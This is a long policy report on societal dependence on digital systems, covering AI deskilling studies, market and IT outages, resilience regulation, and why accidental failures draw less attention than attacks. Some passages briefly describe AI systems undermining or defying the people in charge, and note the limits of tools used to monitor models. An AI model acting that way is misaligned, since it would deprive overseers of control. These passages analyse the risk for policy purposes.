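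Some of the evidence comes from randomised experiments, which are better at isolating the effect of AI. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software developers to write two short programs with unfamiliar programming tools. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole program if asked. All then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did this work. The widest gap was on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why a program is failing. The AI group was only about two minutes faster at writing the programs, a difference that could have been chance.

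Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers who let it do everything averaged 39 per cent, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 per cent, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with fractions. In the second experiment, 585 people took a short test and then worked through a series of problems. Some had an AI assistant, which the researchers removed without warning before the last three problems. People who had used the assistant solved 71 per cent of those three, compared with 77 per cent for people who had never had it. Those who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved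 65 per cent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 per cent.

The session took about 15 minutes, and the participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so some may just have lost interest when the help disappeared. Results also vary by task. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they used it and the researchers detected no loss of skill afterwards.

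Teachers and employers can reduce the loss of skill by having AI assistants guide people instead of giving them answers. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that this approach can prevent the loss, but that researchers have yet to show that people end up more skilled than if they had practised alone.

These experiments measured what people could do minutes after using AI. Nobody has followed a group of engineers or nurses for ten years to see whether those who trained with AI cope worse when it fails. The claim that a whole profession is losing its skills is still a prediction.

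### A crash that took years to explain

People may have all the skill their jobs require and still not understand how a system behaves as a whole. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by nearly 1,000 points in less than half an hour and then recovered most of the loss. Staff at the two market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published preliminary findings after 12 days (SEC, 2010) and a final report after nearly five months.

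Regulators' staff concluded that the flash crash began when traders were already nervous and one firm used a computer program to sell $4.1 billion of contracts regardless of price (PLANSPONSOR, *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*, 2010). Other firms' programs reacted to the sale and to one another, and buyers withdrew.

In 2015, almost five years after the crash, the CFTC accused Navinder Sarao, a London trader, of contributing to it. Its complaint alleged that Sarao had used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, which made it look as though many people wanted to sell. On the day of the crash, these orders made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders then in that market, according to Gulf Times.

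The CFTC's chairman blamed the delay on the complexity of markets. Eric Hunsader, who ran a market data firm, told New Hampshire Public Radio (2015) that his staff had spotted the pattern in the summer of 2010 and that he was shocked the regulator had missed it. People also still disagreed about the cause of the crash. An analysis in farmdoc daily, a University of Illinois publication, cast doubt on whether Sarao had caused it, because his orders usually moved prices by about the smallest possible amount.

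The regulators had detailed trading records and months to study them, so this is good evidence that people can build a market they cannot readily explain. It is weaker evidence of danger, because people can limit the harm from a failure without knowing its cause. During the crash, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused trading in the main contract for five seconds, and prices began to recover. The officials who stopped American flights in November 2026 could make the skies safer before anyone had traced the fault to a router in Arkansas.

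Understanding a failure matters more for preventing the next one. Regulators who blamed only the $4.1 billion sale would have had no reason to look for traders like Sarao. Software engineers are usually better at explaining failures. Microsoft explained its November 2026 email outage within weeks, although its preliminary account was partly wrong.

### Code and proofs that people did not write

Engineers could investigate that outage partly because other engineers had written the software and could read it. That is changing as AI writes more of the code. Anthropic told investors in an October 2026 securities filing that its Claude models had written more than 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026). Each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

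Suppose an engineer contributed 100 lines of code a day in 2024. At 45 times that rate, she would have to read more than nine lines a minute for eight hours to check everything contributed under her name. She probably reads only some of it and relies on automatic tests and other AI models to check the rest.

That does not mean she has lost control of the code or that it is bad. Programmers have long used software that they never read, and they can understand what a program should do without knowing every line. Anthropic's figures measure who wrote the code and how much of it there is, but not how well anyone understands it. The company could test understanding by planting faults in its own systems and recording how long engineers take to find them without AI. Shen and Tamkin's study gives a reason to try this, since finding faults was where the developers who had used AI did worst.

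Researchers in theoretical computer science have the same problem with proofs. The organisers of STOC, one of the field's leading conferences, wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. By November 2026 they had received 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 in previous years. They did not measure how many authors understood their own work, but they introduced a sort of test by requiring a video in which an author explains each paper.

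AI models are harder to understand than other software because nobody wrote their inner workings line by line. Developers train a model on large amounts of data and then have to study what it has learned. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which does this work, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce, and that the team would concentrate on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team's tools for translating a model's internal activity into text are more promising, and Anthropic already uses them to monitor its models, but the team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

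This is the clearest current case of loss of understanding, and it comes from people with good reason to want to understand these models. A company can still test, restrict or switch off a model it does not fully understand. The gap in understanding would endanger an essential service only if the service relied on the model and nobody could run the service without it.

AI can also help people recover understanding that they have lost. Many banks and governments run on programs written by people who retired long ago. Morgan Stanley told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that an AI tool that describes old code in plain English had worked through nine million lines and saved its developers 280,000 hours. That is the bank's own estimate, and it doesn't show whether the developers now understand the code. *Using an LLM to Help With Code Understanding* (Nam, Macvean and colleagues, 2024) tested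 understanding more directly by giving 32 people unfamiliar code and comparing an AI assistant with web search. People completed more tasks with the assistant but did not understand the code significantly better. Today's models are far more capable, so the same experiment might come out differently.

### Working on paper

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines the people in charge, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. It offers a method for identifying how control might fail, but no figures on how often it does. Much of the practical evidence comes from cyberattacks, because they can disable an organisation's computers for weeks and quickly show whether its staff can still intervene.

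In May 2021 criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's national health service, the HSE. The consultancy PwC reviewed the response in *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021). Staff lost access to patient records, laboratory systems and email, and went back to pen and paper. Six days later the attackers released the key to unlock the data, but the HSE did not finish decrypting its servers until late September.

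Nurses could write notes by hand, but radiotherapy stopped at affected public hospitals because the machines need each patient's treatment plan in electronic form. Some patients had to go to private hospitals. A fallback that works for one part of a service may therefore be useless for another. The higher death rate in American hospitals during ransomware attacks gives some idea of the harm that can result.

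Local governments have had similar trouble with less dangerous work. After a cyberattack in May 2019, Baltimore could not process home sales for nearly two weeks. The sales could be handled on paper, but officials had to devise the procedure during the emergency.

Working by hand also creates a backlog. Suppose a hospital laboratory normally does 2,000 tests a day and can manage 400 on paper. After a five-day computer outage, it is 8,000 tests behind. If it can do 2,200 a day once the computers are working again, it will need 40 days to catch up, although doctors would probably cancel some of the tests. A laboratory that could manage 1,200 a day on paper would be only 4,000 behind and could catch up in 20 days.

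### When people can still take over

Some organisations have coped well with losing control of their computers because they still had the staff and equipment to work by hand. In December 2015 attackers took over the controls at three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Lee, Assante and Conway (2016) describe the recovery in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid*. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours without having to repair the computers first. A more modern grid without hand-operated switches might have stayed off for longer.

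In 2019, a ransomware attack disabled thousands of computers at the Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro. According to BBC News's *How a ransomware attack cost one firm £45m* (2019), some retired workers came back to help run the plants using the old methods, though many production lines had to stop. This was possible because people who remembered those methods were still alive and willing to help, and in 20 years the company may not be able to find any.

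Practice can replace those memories, but the kind of practice matters. In Casner's experiment, pilots who said they had practised dealing with puzzling instruments did no better than the others when the instruments failed. The researchers thought the training might cover only a few familiar failures. Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues (2018) tested this idea in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*. Pilots who had practised with varied and unpredictable failures later coped better with a surprise than pilots who had known during training what was coming. Hospitals may therefore learn more from rehearsing varied computer failures, including some that also disable the telephones, than from rehearsing the same two-hour failure every year.

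A useful test of a fallback would measure how much of the normal work people can do by hand, how many mistakes they make and how long they can keep going. A hospital could run one ward on paper for a day, with the computers on standby in case a patient was at risk. Organisations seldom publish such results, so most of what outsiders know comes from real emergencies. These show whether people coped, but not how much more practice would have helped.

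## How much policy attention these risks get, compared with economic and security risks

Few hospitals or power companies publish tests of how well they can work without computers, and few governments require them to. Writers who worry about digital dependence often conclude that policymakers neglect it in favour of the economy and hostile states, which is true of only some parts of the problem. Whether a risk is neglected also depends on what counts as attention, since experts can worry about a risk that no law covers, and officials can list a risk that nobody has prepared for.

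### What experts worry about

The best-known ranking of global risks is in the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026). The Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting of business and political leaders, asked more than 1,300 experts how severe each of 33 risks would be over the next two years and the next ten. These are some of the results:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
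| --- | --- | --- |
| Geoeconomic confrontation (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar measures as weapons) | 1 | 19 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Economic downturn | 11 | 24 |
| Asset bubble burst | 18 | 27 |
| Disruptions to critical infrastructure | 22 | 23 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI | 30 | 5 |

Infrastructure disruption ranks well below trade conflict, cyberattacks and recession over two years, which supports the complaint about neglect. The ten-year ranking doesn't support it, because infrastructure disruption comes just above an economic downturn and four places above a burst asset bubble. A low rank is also a poor guide to how many people a risk could kill. Infectious diseases ranked 27th over two years, although pandemics are on almost every list of global catastrophes.

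The Forum's list of risks has no separate entry for accidental digital failure. The infrastructure entry, which the Forum classes as an economic risk, covers power and water as well as the internet, and sabotage as well as accidents. The Forum groups solar storms, which could cause the longest failures, with earthquakes, volcanic eruptions and other natural disasters. Respondents ranked that group last over a ten-year horizon.

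AI rises from 30th to 5th between the two lists, so respondents seem to see it as serious but distant. The entry covers many kinds of harm, and it is unclear from the ranking how many respondents had loss of control in mind.

The Forum's first report, in 2006, discussed critical infrastructure. In 2007 the Forum ranked "breakdown of critical information infrastructure" as the most likely of 23 risks, though not among the top five for impact. A year later it estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a major breakdown within ten years, at a cost of about $250 billion. The risk ranked fifth for impact in 2014 and sixth in 2020. By 2024 the Forum had replaced it with the broader infrastructure entry and moved it from the technological risks to the economic ones.

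Digital breakdown's earlier ranking of 1st cannot be compared with its later ranking of 22nd, because the Forum used to ask about likelihood and impact separately and now asks about severity. The respondents and the wording of the entry have also changed. Attacks have kept a prominent entry of their own since 2012, when they entered the top five for likelihood, while accidental breakdown is now part of a larger category.

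All of this is evidence of opinion, not policy. An expert might even rank a risk low because she thinks governments already have it under control.

### What governments list and pay for

National risk registers give accidents more space than the Forum's survey does. Britain's 2025 register had separate entries for a national power failure, the simultaneous loss of fixed and mobile phone networks, the loss of satellite timing, severe space weather and a technical failure at a major bank. Officials estimated the chance of accidents as well as attacks, using a five-year period for accidents and a two-year period for attacks. The 2026 register added digital resilience failure.

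Switzerland's civil protection office ranked digital failure even higher. Its 2020 national risk analysis listed a mobile phone network failure among the country's greatest risks, along with a long electricity shortage and an influenza pandemic.

The United States has no public register of this kind. The nearest equivalent, the National Risk Index, rates each county for 18 natural hazards, such as avalanches and wildfires, but leaves out solar storms and digital failures. Congress has addressed space weather, though, in a 2020 law that divides responsibility for forecasting and research among federal agencies.

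Listing a risk takes little effort, so budgets are a better sign of priorities. In 2021 the British government promised £2.6 billion over three years for cybersecurity and for replacing old government computer systems. Its main research programme on space weather at the time had about £20 million. A large difference in funding is reasonable, because cyberattacks happen every day and severe solar storms perhaps once a century or less. Replacing old computers also prevents accidents.

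Warnings had not been lacking. In 2021 a House of Lords committee described how severe space weather could damage satellite navigation, the internet and power supplies, as Behr reported in *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?*

### What the law requires

The World Economic Forum thinks efforts to protect infrastructure over the past two decades concentrated on terrorism, while problems such as corroded pipes and too little spare capacity could build up unnoticed. If digital rules had the same bias, they would cover hackers and leave out faulty updates. Most of them don't:

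| Rules | Who must comply | Do they cover accidents? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NIS2 (EU, 2022) | Most medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors, including energy, health and cloud computing | Yes |
| CER (EU, 2022) | Organisations that governments identify as critical, in 11 sectors | Yes, including natural disasters |
| DORA (EU, 2022) | Banks, insurers and other financial firms, with supervision of their most important technology suppliers | Yes |
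| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (Britain, pending) | Essential services, data centres, and cloud and IT companies | Yes |
| CIRCIA (US, 2022) | Critical infrastructure companies | Mostly not |

Under NIS2, organisations must prepare for fires, floods and power failures as well as hackers. They have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident, send a fuller notification within 72 hours, and normally submit a final report a month after that.

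CER comes closest to dealing with cascades, because it requires each critical organisation to identify which services it needs from other sectors and which sectors rely on it. A water company, for example, would have to consider its electricity supplier and the hospitals that use its water. But CER exempts banks and digital infrastructure from most of these duties on the grounds that NIS2 and DORA already apply to them.

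DORA is the most demanding of the three. Financial firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year and have a plan for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function. The exit plan should help them keep the power to refuse a bad contract. In November 2025 European supervisors named the first 19 technology suppliers they would oversee directly, including the largest cloud companies.

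These laws are much weaker on fallbacks. They require organisations to keep services going or restore them, but largely let each organisation decide how. A hospital could probably satisfy NIS2 with a second data centre and no paper records. The second centre would help if the first flooded, but not if both ran the same faulty software.

American law is narrower. CIRCIA will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious cyber incidents, but it defines an incident as something that endangers information or computers "without lawful authority". That definition fits a break-in much better than a faulty update from an authorised supplier. But phone companies have long had to report large outages whatever the cause, so American rules do cover accidents in some sectors.

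### Britain's bill

Britain's bill would update rules from 2018 and extend them to data centres, companies that manage other organisations' IT, and companies that remotely control large amounts of electricity use. The government justified it mostly by describing attacks. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) from DSIT, the British science and technology department, cite 204 nationally significant cyber incidents in a year, up from 89 a year earlier, as well as hackers linked to Russia, China and Iran.

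The legal definition is broader than that argument. An incident is any event that harms, or could harm, the operation or security of a network or information system, so a router with the wrong settings could count. However, DSIT's two examples of the new definition are both attacks, one using ransomware and the other by intruders who gain access now to do damage later.

Organisations would have to send a first notification within 24 hours and a full one within 72. The existing reporting rules have worked badly. Across all regulated sectors, organisations reported only 13 incidents in 2019, 12 in 2020 and 22 in 2021, and regulators complained that they were learning about some serious incidents from the press. Officials could not have learned much about how attacks or accidents spread from 47 reports in three years.

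Most of the later additions also concern attackers. In August 2026 the government proposed measures that could include a ban on buying from risky suppliers (Woollacott, *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience*, 2026). In October it tabled an amendment on AI-related security incidents, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The same month, the Lords defeated the government twice, voting for a register of foreign powers that threaten Britain's cybersecurity and for regular reviews of whether the law was working. Of these four changes, only the reviews would obviously help with accidents.

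The bill is not yet law. The Lords will consider the latest Commons changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

### What finance gained after 2008

Governments showed after the 2008 financial crisis that they can do much more than this about a systemic risk. In 2009 the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board to monitor risks to the global financial system. Since 2011 the board has published a list of banks whose failure could harm the whole system, and these banks must hold extra capital to absorb losses. The United States, Britain and the EU each created a standing body to look for risks across the financial system rather than in individual banks.

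Supervisors also began regular stress tests, in which they describe a severe recession, calculate how much each bank would lose, and check whether it would have enough capital left. In 2009 American officials tested the 19 largest banking groups and told 10 of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in additional capital.

A test of digital dependence could, like a bank's test, measure a shortfall that someone has to fix. For example, a regulator might ask a water company how it would cope with five days without phone networks or satellite timing. If staff could run the pumps by hand for only two days before they were too tired to continue, the company would be three days short and would have to train more people or install controls that need fewer operators.

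Stress tests reveal only the weaknesses that officials think to look for. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds, but the main scenario in American bank stress tests at the time assumed that rates would fall. A digital regulator could make the same mistake if it tested every company for resistance to hackers but never tested what would happen if a time signal failed.

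No international body does for digital systems what the Financial Stability Board does for banks. ITU sets technical standards, and in 2024 it helped set up an advisory body on submarine cables, but neither can order a cloud company to keep spare capacity. No international body publishes a list of the technology companies whose failure would do the most harm across all sectors. The EU lists 19 technology companies, but only for their importance to finance.

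Finance has the strictest rules on digital failure. In 2024 the European Central Bank tested how 109 banks would respond to and recover from a cyberattack that had already got past their defences. British banks had until March 2022 to set a limit on how long customers could tolerate losing each important service. Since March 2025 they have had to be able to stay within those limits during a severe disruption, whatever the cause. Regulators introduced these rules partly to protect financial stability, so an economic motive has produced some of the best protection against digital accidents. Few other sectors face rules this specific, even though people are more likely to die if a hospital loses its computers than if a bank does.

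### The Lords committee's "Are we ready?"

The House of Lords National Resilience Committee wants to extend this kind of testing to the rest of the economy. In its report of 16 November 2026, it recommends that companies and public services be required by statute to run routine stress tests. The committee found the government "complacent" and the country underprepared, with dozens of resilience committees, plans and strategies that mostly don't link up.

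Several of its other recommendations would help with a digital failure:

- A Cabinet minister would be responsible only for resilience, with a senior official as chief resilience officer.
- The prime minister would make an annual statement on resilience to Parliament.
- The government would set up backup communications for major emergencies and test them regularly, according to UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026).
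- It would widen cybersecurity regulation beyond the pending bill and make sure regulators could afford to enforce it.
- It would abandon plans to switch off television broadcasts by aerial, which people could still use to get information if the internet failed.

The last of these matters because switching off the broadcasts would remove a working fallback. People may not miss it until the main system stops, as in Forster's story.

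The committee also heard that there is little spare repair capacity. DIGIT's *Are We Unprepared For Major Cyber Disruption?* (2026) reports evidence from BT, the telecoms company, that it had access to just two cable repair ships, one French-owned and generally unavailable, and the other 35 years old. Either ship could be used to repair damage from an undersea landslide as well as from sabotage.

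Even so, the committee's summary opens with hostile states, naming Russia, China and Iran, and with more than 90,000 attempted cyberattacks a year on Britain's defence systems. It doesn't mention the 2024 CrowdStrike failure, which was part of the committee's evidence. The UK Government (2026) takes a similar approach and describes domestic resilience as a fundamental part of national security.

Some measures funded under the heading of security also help in accidents. A tested backup radio network works whether an attack or an accident caused the failure. Other measures, such as sharing intelligence about hackers or banning risky foreign suppliers, would not have prevented Microsoft's outage or the grounding of American flights. If ministers mostly fund measures like these, spending on digital security could rise without doing much for people caught in an accident.

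It is too early to know what ministers will accept. Martin (2026), in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, reports that the Cabinet Office said it would carefully review the report. Martin also reports that the bill has been in development for more than five years and leaves out most of the public sector. A senior official at the Government Cyber Unit told the committee that government and the public sector had "extremely low levels of resilience".

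### Attention to loss of control

Heads of government have begun to address loss of control over AI. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Britain's plan to use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

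So far this is a diplomatic aim rather than a rule. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026).

Members of the US Congress have put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI models, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ in other ways:

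- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

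None of these is law, but some existing rules address human control of AI. A California law of 2025 requires large AI developers to report certain serious incidents, including loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee and stop them. High-risk systems include AI used as a safety component in electricity, water and road traffic. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules by more than a year.

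These measures mainly address AI systems that do something dangerous. They would do little about the slower loss of control that Winner and Kulveit et al. describe, in which people keep the legal right to leave a system but depend on it too much to do so. A company might use only approved AI models, each with a working off switch, and still be unable to operate with them switched off.

Some laws make it easier to leave or refuse a digital system, though usually for other reasons. The EU's Data Act, which is meant partly to increase competition, requires cloud companies to help customers move to a rival and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. Norway strengthened customers' right to pay in cash in October 2024. Few people would classify either as a law about loss of control.

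### Where the neglect is

European and British officials list accidental digital failures as risks alongside attacks, and the main European rules cover such accidents. Cybersecurity gets far more attention as a security issue, and payments get more as an economic issue. DSIT's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) lists the bill's aims as protecting everyday services, national security and economic stability, so all three can motivate a single law.

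These risks appear on risk lists but get little follow-up. Outside finance, few organisations have to show how long they could manage without their usual systems, and hardly any rules require them to keep a non-digital fallback. No official is both responsible for digital dependence across all sectors and empowered to make those sectors prepare for it.

Gradual loss of control gets less attention than sudden loss of control over AI, and loss of understanding probably gets the least. Regulators can require a company to report an outage within 24 hours, but they rarely check whether its staff could explain the outage.

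## Why accidental failure and loss of control get less attention

An explanation of this neglect is not much use if it implies that people should neglect cyberattacks as well, since officials talk about those constantly. It should also fit other risks. Finance, terrorism and pandemics have all had a major crisis since 2001, so we can compare how much attention they got before and after:

| Risk | Before the crisis | After the crisis |
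| --- | --- | --- |
| Terrorism, 2001 | An official inquiry found that it had not been the overriding security concern of either the Clinton or the Bush government | Within ten weeks, Congress made airport screening a federal job |
| Finance, 2008 | World Economic Forum experts ranked a collapse in asset prices first for impact in both 2007 and 2008 | New international board, extra capital for banks and regular stress tests |
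| Pandemics, 2020 | Forum experts ranked infectious diseases tenth for impact in January 2020 | First for impact a year later, but 27th over two years by 2026 |

In each case some people had warned governments, but governments did most of their work after the damage. By contrast, governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the millennium bug, an accidental digital failure, before it had done much harm. This makes it a useful test for any theory about why people ignore such failures.

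### Risks that are hard to picture

Risk attenuation is the social process by which a risk receives less attention than its likely harm warrants. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, give radon gas, car accidents and smoking as possible examples. The idea comes from a 1988 paper, *The social amplification of risk*, which tried to explain the opposite case, in which some risks that experts consider minor cause great public concern. News of a danger reaches most people through scientists, journalists, officials and friends, who each pass on only part of it and add their own interpretation.

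Schweizer, Goble and Renn (2022), in *Social perception of systemic risks*, argue that systemic risks are especially prone to attenuation. They contrast these with conventional risks, which stay within limits and have causes that people can trace and deal with. Renn (2016), in *Systemic Risks*, gives the example of a school fire. Sprinklers and fire drills protect the children, insurance pays for most of the damage, and lessons resume within days.

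Schweizer and colleagues describe systemic risks as complex, international and partly a matter of chance. Such risks also have tipping points, so a system can seem fine until it suddenly fails. The failure of Microsoft's Exchange Online email service on 12 November 2026 had all of these features. The faulty servers had worked normally for more than three months, so everyone who relied on them had a reason to keep doing so.

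The Research Institute for Sustainability's *Why Systemic Risks Are Often Underestimated* (2021) describes how such features affect people. Complex dangers seem implausible because they are counterintuitive. When scientists give a range instead of a firm answer, people treat the research as unfinished and hard to act on. Most people cannot check the arguments themselves and become frustrated when the evidence changes. Digital media then spread misinterpretations and divide people into camps.

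Some of this applies well to solar storms. A minister who hears that the chance of a severe storm in the next ten years is between 2 and 12 per cent may decide to wait until the experts agree. The point about rival camps applies less well, because few people argue on social media about the risk to electrical transformers.

The main problem with this explanation is that cyberattacks are also complex, uncertain and international. Climate change, the main example in the institute's summary, is too, yet the Forum's experts ranked extreme weather as the top risk over the next ten years. Schweizer and colleagues could reply that governments still do too little about the climate, but that would show a lack of action, not of attention. People can even be too alarmed by a systemic risk. Renn describes how people refused to eat British beef during Britain's BSE ("mad cow") crisis, despite evidence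 that it posed little danger.

The financial system was about as complicated in 2009 as in 2007, so complexity cannot explain why governments suddenly took its risks seriously, though it may help explain why they had not done so earlier. The millennium bug involved millions of programs worldwide, but anyone could understand that a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. How easily people can explain a risk may therefore matter more than how complex it is.

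### What counts as too little attention

Claiming that a risk gets too little attention requires knowing how much it should get. The social scientists Steve Rayner and Arie Rip raised this objection to the idea of amplification and attenuation. According to Kasperson and colleagues, Rayner thought it treated the experts' view of a risk as the correct one, which everyone else distorts. The James Hutton Institute, a Scottish research organisation, says Rip asked whether the framework describes real miscalculations or just makes value judgements.

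Later researchers suggested dropping the idea of a correct view and studying how people come to accuse one another of overreacting or underreacting. This avoids the objection, but it can't be used to judge whether, for example, a government should spend more on backup radios. Researchers studying the American opioid crisis had the same difficulty. They found that the framework helped them understand why the public response was so muted before 2011, but not whether society's responses were appropriate. They also found that it gave too little weight to economic incentives.

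It is easier to judge whether a risk gets the right amount of attention when someone has counted the harm. Renn reports that of every 100,000 Germans, about 11,000 die of cancers that are very likely due to smoking or an unhealthy diet, and about 26 die of cancers due to pesticide residues or preservatives in food. Some environmental organisations put the second figure as high as 240. Even at that higher figure, Germans who worry more about pesticides than about smoking probably have their priorities wrong.

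Nobody has comparable figures for digital dependence, so we cannot say how much attention it deserves in total, but we can find gaps in attention by comparing similar cases. Suppose a criminal attack takes down one hospital's computers for ten hours, and a faulty update takes down another's for just as long. The patients are in much the same danger. If the law requires a report only on the attack, officials will learn less from the faulty update, for no good medical reason.

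### Competition between risks

Beck thought that risks compete for public attention. Fear of a financial crash can draw attention away from climate change, for example, and fear of terrorism can draw it away from digital surveillance. He considered this competition one of the main barriers to public recognition of the danger from digital control.

There is some evidence from American disaster spending that threats compete for attention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 presidential election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election. Floods and earthquakes had not become less dangerous, and Healy and Malhotra think a shift in priorities towards terrorism explains the fall.

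However, the government greatly increased its grants to fire departments over the same period, mostly because of terrorism. With those grants included, spending rose to $3.55 per person. Much of the equipment could also be useful in a natural disaster. Attention to one risk can therefore draw money away from another while still funding equipment that helps with both.

Competition for attention probably affects news coverage as well. The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 came six days after a gunman shot at Donald Trump and two days before Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential election. In a quieter month it might have stayed in the headlines longer.

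Knowing that risks compete for attention does not let us predict which will get the most, though. Terrorism got more attention than finance in 2002 and less in 2009, but we know this only because we know when the crises happened. The total amount of attention can also change. In May 2021, during the pandemic, a ransomware attack shut down a major American fuel pipeline, and the Biden administration issued new cybersecurity rules the same month.

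Beck also argued that governments are poorly suited to protect digital freedom because they benefit from digital control. A state's power and legitimacy rest on its promise of security, so security always seems to take priority over freedom. Citizens may not object much, since they treat digital media almost as an extra sense and young people do not seem to fear surveillance.

Events after Edward Snowden's disclosures only partly support this. In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, and the EU's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' data to the United States. But Congress renewed another major surveillance power in 2018 and 2024. Elected politicians and judges restrained the intelligence agencies, though less than Beck would have wanted.

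The argument applies to some kinds of loss of control. For example, a tax office that can see every card payment has a reason not to mind if people stop using cash. The argument does not extend to accidents, because no government gains from a blackout or a broken cable.

### Attacks and accidents

UNDRR and its partners think accidents get less attention than attacks because their causes are harder to see, whereas cyber incidents "usually announce themselves". During a ransomware attack, a hospital worker sees a demand for money on her computer, but she sees no such clue when a distant data centre overheats.

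Attacks also get more attention because they have a culprit. The UN report does not mention this reason, but it probably matters at least as much. Journalists can write about the attackers, prosecutors can charge them, and ministers can promise to stop them. An accidental failure, such as one caused by a worn-out cooling fan, is a harder subject for a political speech.

The contrast between attacks and accidents is weaker than it first appears. Spies try to avoid detection, and in 2020 intruders who had hidden code in SolarWinds software went unnoticed for months. The CrowdStrike failure was obvious. The company admitted responsibility within hours, and one of its executives apologised to Congress in September 2024. UNDRR and its partners accept that attacks and accidents overlap, since an accident can create openings for attackers. Criminals exploited the CrowdStrike failure by sending fake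 offers of help.

The histories of finance and pandemics show that a risk can get attention without an enemy. Nobody planned the 2008 financial crisis, and most governments treated Covid as a natural disaster, but both did enormous damage. An enemy may matter more when the damage is smaller. The September 11 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and the United States created a new government department in response. UNDRR and its partners report that the 2003 heatwave caused more than 70,000 extra deaths in western Europe. France introduced a national heat plan the following year, but no country reorganised its government to deal with heat.

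Sudden loss of control over AI may also get more attention than gradual loss partly because it involves a visible adversary. People can easily imagine an AI system that defies its operators, and they know which companies build AI systems. When a school slowly changes its teaching to suit its marking software, there is no adversary and no obvious person to blame.

### Who pays when a shared supplier fails

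Companies often save money by using the same supplier as everyone else, but if that supplier fails, much of the harm falls on other people. Suppose ten wholesalers deliver medicines to a country's pharmacies. Each can run its ordering system with the same large cloud company or pay £1 million a year more for a small one that no other wholesaler uses. Every cloud company, large or small, has a 10 per cent chance each year of failing for a day.

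Each of the ten wholesalers loses £2 million of business if its system fails. If only one system fails, pharmacies order from the other wholesalers and patients hardly notice. If all ten fail on the same day, patients, pharmacies and hospitals lose a total of £200 million.

Each wholesaler expects to lose £200,000 a year (10 per cent of £2 million) from failures whichever supplier it chooses, so it picks the large company and saves £1 million. If all ten do this, they save £10 million a year. But the rest of the country now has a 10 per cent chance each year of losing £200 million, an expected loss of £20 million. With ten separate suppliers, the chance of all ten failing on the same day would be close to zero.

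Each wholesaler's decision to share a supplier is rational. Any wholesaler that moved to a separate one would pay the full £1 million, and most of the benefit would go to others. It might even prefer to fail together with its rivals, because its customers would then have nowhere else to go. UNDRR and its partners similarly say that hidden dependencies arise from individually rational decisions. The people who make these decisions cannot assess their effects on the whole system.

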